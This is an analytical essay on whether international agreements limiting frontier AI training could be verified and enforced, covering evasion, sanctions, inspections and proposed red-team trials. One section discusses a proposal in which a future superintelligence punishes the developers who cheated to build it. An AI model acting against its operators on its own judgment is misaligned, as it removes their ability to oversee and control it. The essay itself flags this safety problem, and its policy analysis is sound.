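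A government that wants to leave the agreement and build superintelligence has no reason to obey it. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in less than a year. It might also stop complying without formally withdrawing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Russia suspended its participation in New START, a successor to the 1991 START treaty, while accusing the United States of non-compliance.

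Scher and colleagues suggest stronger safeguards that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, make chips depend on regular approval from several countries, or move important data centres to a third country. Such measures would work faster than sanctions. But a switch could also cripple the economy of a country that had complied, so governments would need great confidence in whoever controlled it.

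MIRI proposes rewards for joining and pressure on countries that never do. Members would share computing power for approved uses and help poorer countries with the costs of joining. Outsiders would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and members would ban imports of outsiders' AI services. Members' citizens could not legally help with forbidden research abroad. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members could take the same protective actions against it as against a member that cheated.

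The trade measures have good precedents. The Montreal Protocol restricted its members' trade with non-members in the gases it controlled, and eventually every country joined. The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits sales of certain chemicals to non-members. Denying a country chips would be a powerful threat, although smuggling would weaken it and China is developing its own chip supply chain.

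The proposal has a weaker legal basis for attacking outsiders. A treaty can't take away the rights of a country that didn't sign it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how far it allows a country to strike first, and counting the training of an AI model as an armed attack would be a very broad reading.

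MIRI also recognises that a single country outside the agreement could cause it to collapse. If that country rushed to build superintelligence and the members doubted that they could stop it, some might abandon the limits and join the race. Their willingness to comply therefore depends partly on how much they trust each other to enforce the agreement.

### Letting the AI punish the cheat

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes a threat that no government would have to carry out. Countries and companies would publicly agree that anyone who breaks a widely endorsed AI agreement should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligence would learn of this from its training data and could punish the people who had cheated to build it, or refuse to reward them.

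The idea addresses the fear that a successful cheater would be too powerful to punish, because the AI that made the cheater powerful would also impose the punishment. Suppose the AI would impose a loss twice as large as the gain from cheating. By the formula, its developers would then expect a net loss from cheating if they thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that the AI would punish them.

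It is hard to see why a determined cheat would think the chance of punishment by a superintelligence was that high, since developers who control the training could try to make the system loyal to themselves. Manheim replies that a system with no respect for earlier promises would be untrustworthy and dangerous to its makers too. That is a good reason not to build one, but people reckless enough to cheat may also be overconfident about controlling what they build. Punishment by a superintelligence would also raise safety problems, because it requires a system that acts against its operators. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally", and it would be unwise to weaken any other penalty because of it.

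### Would anyone carry out the threat?

MIRI argues that if leaders believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone, they would threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of countries that refused monitoring, even at the risk of military retaliation. MIRI calls this "verification at gunpoint".

Leaders who shared that belief would probably enforce the agreement, but they would also have little desire to cheat. The threat matters most when one government doesn't share the belief, and that government is likely to treat a strike on its data centres as ordinary aggression. The draft asks members not to retaliate against justified protective actions. That promise would offer little protection if the country under attack denied the violation, and a country accused of breaking the main rules may not feel bound by the rule against retaliation.

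The draft's precedents for using force also involve targets much weaker than China or the United States. Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's enrichment plant, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. An attack on China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so each government may doubt that the other would carry out such an attack.

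Force can also damage verification. UN inspectors left Iraq just before the 1998 bombing and did not return for almost four years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, shortly after the air strikes. An attack on a data centre might also come after the developer had copied the model elsewhere.

A smaller penalty that governments will almost certainly impose can deter cheating better than a severe one that they probably won't. Suppose a country gains 100 by cheating, inspectors have a 50% chance of finding the violation, and a country that is punished also loses what it gained. If the penalty is 1,000 but governments have only a 5% chance of imposing it once a violation is found, cheating still gains the country 72.5 on average. If the penalty is 200 and the chance is 90%, cheating loses it 35 on average. Drafters could make a penalty more likely by requiring chip deliveries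 to stop automatically whenever a country refuses an inspection, and to resume only after inspectors have been in.

War on the Rocks describes an arrangement in which parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what happens next. Shlomit Wagman, who formerly chaired the FATF's risk group, similarly proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the U.S. and Chinese governments choose warning signs that would require developers to slow or pause before a dangerous ability appeared. Agreeing early would save time and make it harder for governments to invent an excuse for doing nothing, though they could still dispute whether the evidence met the standard.

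A government can test its response to a violation before it signs the agreement. It could give the officials who would choose the response an ambiguous case, such as odd power readings at a rival's data centre that the rival blames on a faulty sensor, and three days to decide. NIPP (2018) lists useful questions for such an exercise, including how the violator might fend off a response and which side cares more about the outcome. The organisers should record how long the officials took, what penalty they chose, and whether they would have chosen the same one against an ally.

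## Weighing the published claims

Most officials will never run these tests themselves. Instead, they will read a report or article that concludes an AI agreement would or wouldn't hold. Four questions help them decide how far to believe it.

### What to ask about a claim

A claim that an agreement would resist evasion is testable only if it specifies the violation and how much the violator could spend. Inspectors who would catch a company training a model in its main data centre may have no chance of catching a government that spreads the work over two hidden sites.

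A claim that a scheme resists evasion is more credible if people with no stake in the answer have tried to break the scheme and failed. Suppose a reader thinks a scheme has a 30% chance of being sound. Its designers would probably call it sound either way, say 90% of the time if it is and 70% of the time if it isn't, so their approval raises the reader's estimate only to about 36%. If outsiders would fail to break a sound scheme 90% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time, their failure raises the estimate to about 56%.

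One way to weigh a published claim is to look for the failures its writer left out. Optimists often assume that somebody will act once inspectors raise an alarm. Sceptics often describe a way to cheat but don't consider what it would cost, how many people would know about it, or whether it would work at full scale. Sceptics made this mistake with the 70-kiloton muffled nuclear test.

And what sort of evidence supports the claim?

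| Evidence | Example | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Drafters explain why cheating would fail | Whether they overlooked something |
| Simulation | Rahman's model of a split training run | Whether its assumptions hold at full scale |
| Prototype | A chip's security feature under attack in a laboratory | Whether it would survive in a building the cheat controls |
| Field exercise | Investigators order radioactive material with forged licences | How a richer and more patient attacker would do |
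| Operating experience | Nuclear inspections in Iraq, chip export controls | Whether the new regime would resemble the old one |

Evidence lower in the table is usually stronger, but only if it concerns the kind of violation in question. A good simulation of a government hiding a training run is better evidence of whether an AI agreement would resist evasion than decades of experience with a ban that nobody wanted to break.

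AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside the staff of AI labs and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. It claims that an unapproved training run would then be about as easy to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air traffic controller. That is plausible at a site where inspectors work, but a careful cheat would train elsewhere, and the comparison gives no reason to think that inspectors would find the other site. The claim is also supported only by argument.

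### The Oxford study

The most thorough case for optimism is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's July 2025 study, by Ben Harack and 26 colleagues. They examine five families of agreement and judge whether governments could verify an example of each today and after five years of serious effort.

| Type of agreement | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years' work? |
|---|---|---|---|
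| Transfer knowledge | Share what is known about AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Fund a joint international project | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Set rules for the work data centres do | No | Yes |
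| Regulate | Set rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits in the first two rows arise because the country that sends knowledge or chips has to accept that the recipient may misuse them.

Harack and colleagues deliberately choose assumptions that make the problem hard. They assume that developers can train large models across many sites with very little loss of efficiency, so an agreement has to cover small data centres too. This is harsher than Rahman's model, in which a run over 34 sites was only 37% efficient. They also assume that algorithmic progress may be rapid, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to regulate that work in detail, so inspectors must be able to check it without learning the secrets.

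They draw three conclusions from this. The first is that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would need heavy investment first. Rules on computing in data centres are among those that need investment, and could become verifiable within a few years. The second is that the same work would not remove the technical and political obstacles to other agreements, above all detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. The third is that research and policy decisions made now could make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to the security of the states that join.

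In the proposed scheme for data centres, simple devices built only for verification would record what the chips do. A separate data centre, which both governments had examined, would then check those records and reveal only whether the rules had been followed. Neither side would have to let the other read its code or data.

The table can also be used to assess diplomatic agreements. The understanding on military AI that Scott Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit belongs in the bottom row. Even after five years of work, each side would have only a limited ability to tell whether the other was keeping to it.

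The study does unusually well on the first of the four questions because it states its assumptions about the adversary and makes them severe. But none of the four assumptions concerns chips that a party never declares, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect an agreement to fail there first. The evidence for the main finding is also mostly argument. Harack and colleagues point out that cryptography already lets computers across the Internet verify one another. But most Internet users want to protect their own secret keys, while a government cheating on a treaty would be attacking devices in its own buildings. Attackers have beaten similar protections on devices in their possession.

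The time estimate also deserves some caution. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that metering inside chips would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. Separate devices could be quicker because governments could fit them to existing chips. Either period would begin when governments start serious work, and Harack's team did not predict that they would.

### "Technically sufficient" if adopted today

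Scher and colleagues believe that their draft treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today. At first sight this contradicts the Oxford study, which rates rules on data centre computing as unverifiable today, and Aaron Scher is an author of both. (The Oxford authors did not all have to agree with every claim.)

Most of the contradiction disappears because the two agreements demand different things. The Oxford team wanted to verify detailed rules while protecting everyone's secrets. The draft treaty would use cruder methods: gathering chips into monitored sites, putting inspectors inside those sites, and switching off whatever the inspectors can't check. Some of the contradiction remains because the draft would also keep existing AI services running, so inspectors would have to distinguish that work from forbidden training. Scher (2025)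 acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that telling harmless AI work from dangerous work is difficult.

The violation in this claim is building superintelligence, which is a much bigger undertaking than breaking the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. Rahman showed that a party might break the limit with two sites and $1.6 million, but a model of that size may be far from superintelligent. His result doesn't refute the claim, but it does show that the draft can't reliably enforce its limit. The draft's success therefore depends on how much more than 10²⁴ FLOP a superintelligence would need, which is unknown.

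Rahman's test came from MIRI, the institute that wrote the draft. MIRI deserves credit for publishing an attack on its own proposal and amending the text in response, which few treaty advocates have done. But people who share an employer may share blind spots, and only an outside team could show whether Rahman and the drafters do.

The word "technically" in the claim sets aside whether governments would sign the treaty, fund it and punish violators, and Scher and colleagues say openly that the political will does not yet exist. The claim is also limited to "today", and they warn that new AI abilities or development methods could make the treaty less effective. At the rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, after one year's delay a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what now takes between 3 and 60 times as much compute. Anyone who cites the 2025 claim to support a treaty that might start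 in 2028 therefore needs new evidence that it still holds.

The best defence of the draft is that it doesn't rely on the training limit alone. A party that cheated would also have to evade the restrictions on research, keep skilled staff quiet, and finish before the other parties attacked its data centres. These obstacles make cheating less likely to succeed, but nobody has measured by how much.

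### Daley's feedback loop

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, is a constructive sceptic. He considers a modest agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without capping either country's progress. He assumes that both governments want warning of each other's runs, then asks what could still go wrong.

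He draws three warnings from arms control. One, from Coe and Vaynman, is that access that proves compliance also exposes secrets. A monitor who checks how a cluster is connected and how busy it is could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work.

The second warning is that better monitoring technology also makes spying easier. Reports that look harmless one at a time can reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments when someone combines them with satellite images, job advertisements and power records. AI will make such inferences easier, and the other side can store today's data until it has better tools. The third warning, from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is that politicians decide how much verification is adequate. Opponents of an agreement can use any remaining doubt to demand more.

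Daley's contribution is to connect the three. Fear of spying leads the inspected state to restrict its data. The missing data leaves doubt about compliance, and opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. Those checks increase the fear of spying and restart the cycle, so a better sensor could make an agreement harder to reach.

A simple calculation shows what this argument depends on. Suppose one side asks for ten extra inspections, and each demand provokes enough secrecy to cause a new demand r times as large. If r is less than 1, the total number demanded is

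10 / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the two sides settle at 20 extra inspections, which they might both accept. If r is 0.9, the total is 100. If r is 1 or more, the demands never stop. Daley gives good reasons to think the loop exists, but his arguments and historical examples don't establish the value of r.

One reply is that good design can make r smaller. The INF Treaty's missile sensor is a precedent. Daley wants the same for AI and calls it filterability, meaning that inspectors can separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party can check what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks. Daley considers it still conjecture that anyone could do this for a whole regime against a hostile state. Harack's team is more hopeful, and experiments could show who is right.

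### Negotiators who expect no treaty

*Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty* is based on interviews that Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, held with leading negotiators in 2026. Jeremie Harris told the podcast host Liron Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers instead expect a deal after an AI accident, which they think will eventually kill a great many people and lead the American president to go directly to Xi and ask China to stop. They want the United States to prepare for that moment because it does not yet have the technology to check confidently whether China has stopped.

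This claim is about whether governments would sign a treaty, and it is little evidence of whether a signed treaty would resist evasion. Experienced negotiators are good sources on what governments would sign, since they know what governments have refused before. Anyone who relies on the interviews should still check how many people took part, which treaties they had worked on, and whether any of them had negotiated with China about AI.

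Seth Center led the American delegation at the U.S.-China talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. He told WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side chose not to take the risks seriously and sought geopolitical advantage. But he thinks conditions have changed, because more Chinese researchers now worry about the risks, the country's leaders speak about them a little more openly, and having several capable models of its own gives China confidence.

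The Senate is a real obstacle because a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, but presidents can make agreements in other ways. Congress approved the 1972 interim limits on American and Soviet missiles by ordinary majorities, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran never went to the Senate as a treaty. Such deals are easier to make but also easier to abandon, as President Trump showed when he left the Iran deal in 2018. In November 2024, months after the failed Geneva talks, the American and Chinese presidents also agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time, called this "a breaking of the seal" (Los Angeles Times, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The agreement shows that the two governments can agree on something about AI, but it involved no inspections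 and restricted nothing that either was known to want.

Governments can also change each other's incentives. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal.

The sceptics disagree about how China views AI arms control. Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. NIPP published the opposite view, that China strongly favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law. NIPP's contributors cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct in the Cold War as precedents. Both views lead to pessimism, but they predict different behaviour. China should be eager to sign an agreement with weak inspections and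 resist strong ones if NIPP's contributors are right, but wary of both if Sullivan is right. Any Chinese response to an American offer that included strict inspections of both countries' data centres would provide some evidence.

The Soviet precedent is also too mixed to fully support this argument. The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale over biological weapons, where it faced no inspections, but it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the INF Treaty, which included inspections.

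### Is AI too general to control?

Unlike a missile, AI has thousands of uses, most of them harmless. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) reports the sceptics' argument that a general-purpose technology from the civilian economy will be exceptionally hard to control. CNAS thought a complete ban on military uses of AI was probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available. On this view, a government that tried to control AI would have to supervise most of the computing in the economy.

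Supporters of compute limits reasonably answer that they propose to control only large stocks of advanced chips, not all of AI or all computers. Harack and colleagues point out that chips designed for AI greatly outperform other kinds, so a developer who avoided them would be at a serious disadvantage. The Chemical Weapons Convention also regulates a general-purpose technology without supervising every use of chlorine.

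The answer to the sceptics works as long as dangerous training needs a large number of special chips. Their argument gets stronger each year that the number falls, and at some point the two sides would no longer disagree.

Monitoring data centres is also difficult because the same chips do permitted and forbidden work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software that examines power use, network traffic and similar signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy. The tests took place in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically measured the accuracy when an operator disguises the work, so the result is not strong evidence against the sceptics. The paper also finds that, of the 20 hardware mechanisms it reviews, the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

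### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Some of these disputes are about facts, and experiments could narrow them. Others are about what governments will do or should accept.

| Question | More hopeful view | More sceptical view | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can devices expose forbidden work when the owner is cheating? | Yes, after a few years of development | Attackers keep breaking similar devices | Independent attacks on prototypes |
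| Can inspectors check compliance without learning secrets? | Yes, with the right hardware | Some leakage is unavoidable and AI makes it worse | Tests that measure what a hostile analyst can infer |
| Will the United States and China agree? | Yes, if the danger or the pressure grows | Not to a formal treaty | Only negotiation |
| Is a small chance of undetected cheating acceptable? | Yes, because racing is worse | No, because the cheat could win everything | No experiment |

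The last row causes the most confusion, because people who seem to disagree about acceptable risk often disagree instead about what would happen without an agreement. Suppose two officials both think an agreement would leave a 5% chance that a rival cheats its way to a decisive lead. The first believes an unrestricted race has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the second believes the chance is 2%. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, the first should sign and the second should refuse, even though they agree about the inspections. Better inspections would change the second official's mind only if they cut the chance of such cheating below 2%.

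The officials would still disagree on some points even if they agreed on every probability. They might differ on whether losing to a dictatorship is as bad as a catastrophe for everyone or much less bad, and on how many harmless uses of AI are worth giving up for a little more safety. Analysts can help by publishing the chance of failure with and without an agreement side by side, so that readers can see which of these disagreements they are having.

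### The trial that is missing

None of the studies discussed so far reports an inspection exercise for an AI agreement, in which one team hid a training run and another tried to find it, or an independent red-team trial of a complete agreement under realistic conditions. Of the closest examples, Apart Research's event examined a proposal on paper, Rahman's attack was a simulation from the drafters' own institute, and the British trial of chip security features had nobody trying to cheat. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day research sprint in April 2026 with about 60 arms control specialists and students, but they were analysing data on past agreements.

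Arms control offers better examples. In 1967, as part of a programme called Cloud Gap, the United States field-tested a plan to let inspectors watch the destruction of nuclear weapons. The organisers mixed fakes with real weapons and recorded how well the inspectors could tell them apart and how much secret information the inspectors picked up. An international Group of Scientific Experts later spent two decades developing and testing methods for monitoring nuclear explosions, and did much of this work before governments had agreed to negotiate a complete test ban. Daley recommends similar joint testing for AI, in much shorter cycles, and thinks national or unofficial teams could start it.

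A company could lend a few small data centres for a first exercise, which would not need rival governments or a dangerous model. The organisers could scale down the legal limit so that a harmless run counted as a violation. Some sites would comply and others would cheat, and the inspectors would have only the powers in the draft agreement. The organisers would record how many violations the inspectors found, how long they took, how often they accused an honest site, and what else they learned. Daley suggests agreeing on the attackers' resources beforehand, disclosing who paid, and having another team repeat the work. A panel that both sides trust could keep the successful methods of cheating secret and publish only the results and their margins of error.

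Those margins would be wide at first. If inspectors caught nine of ten hidden runs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Still, it would be the first such estimate based on tests in which people were trying to cheat.
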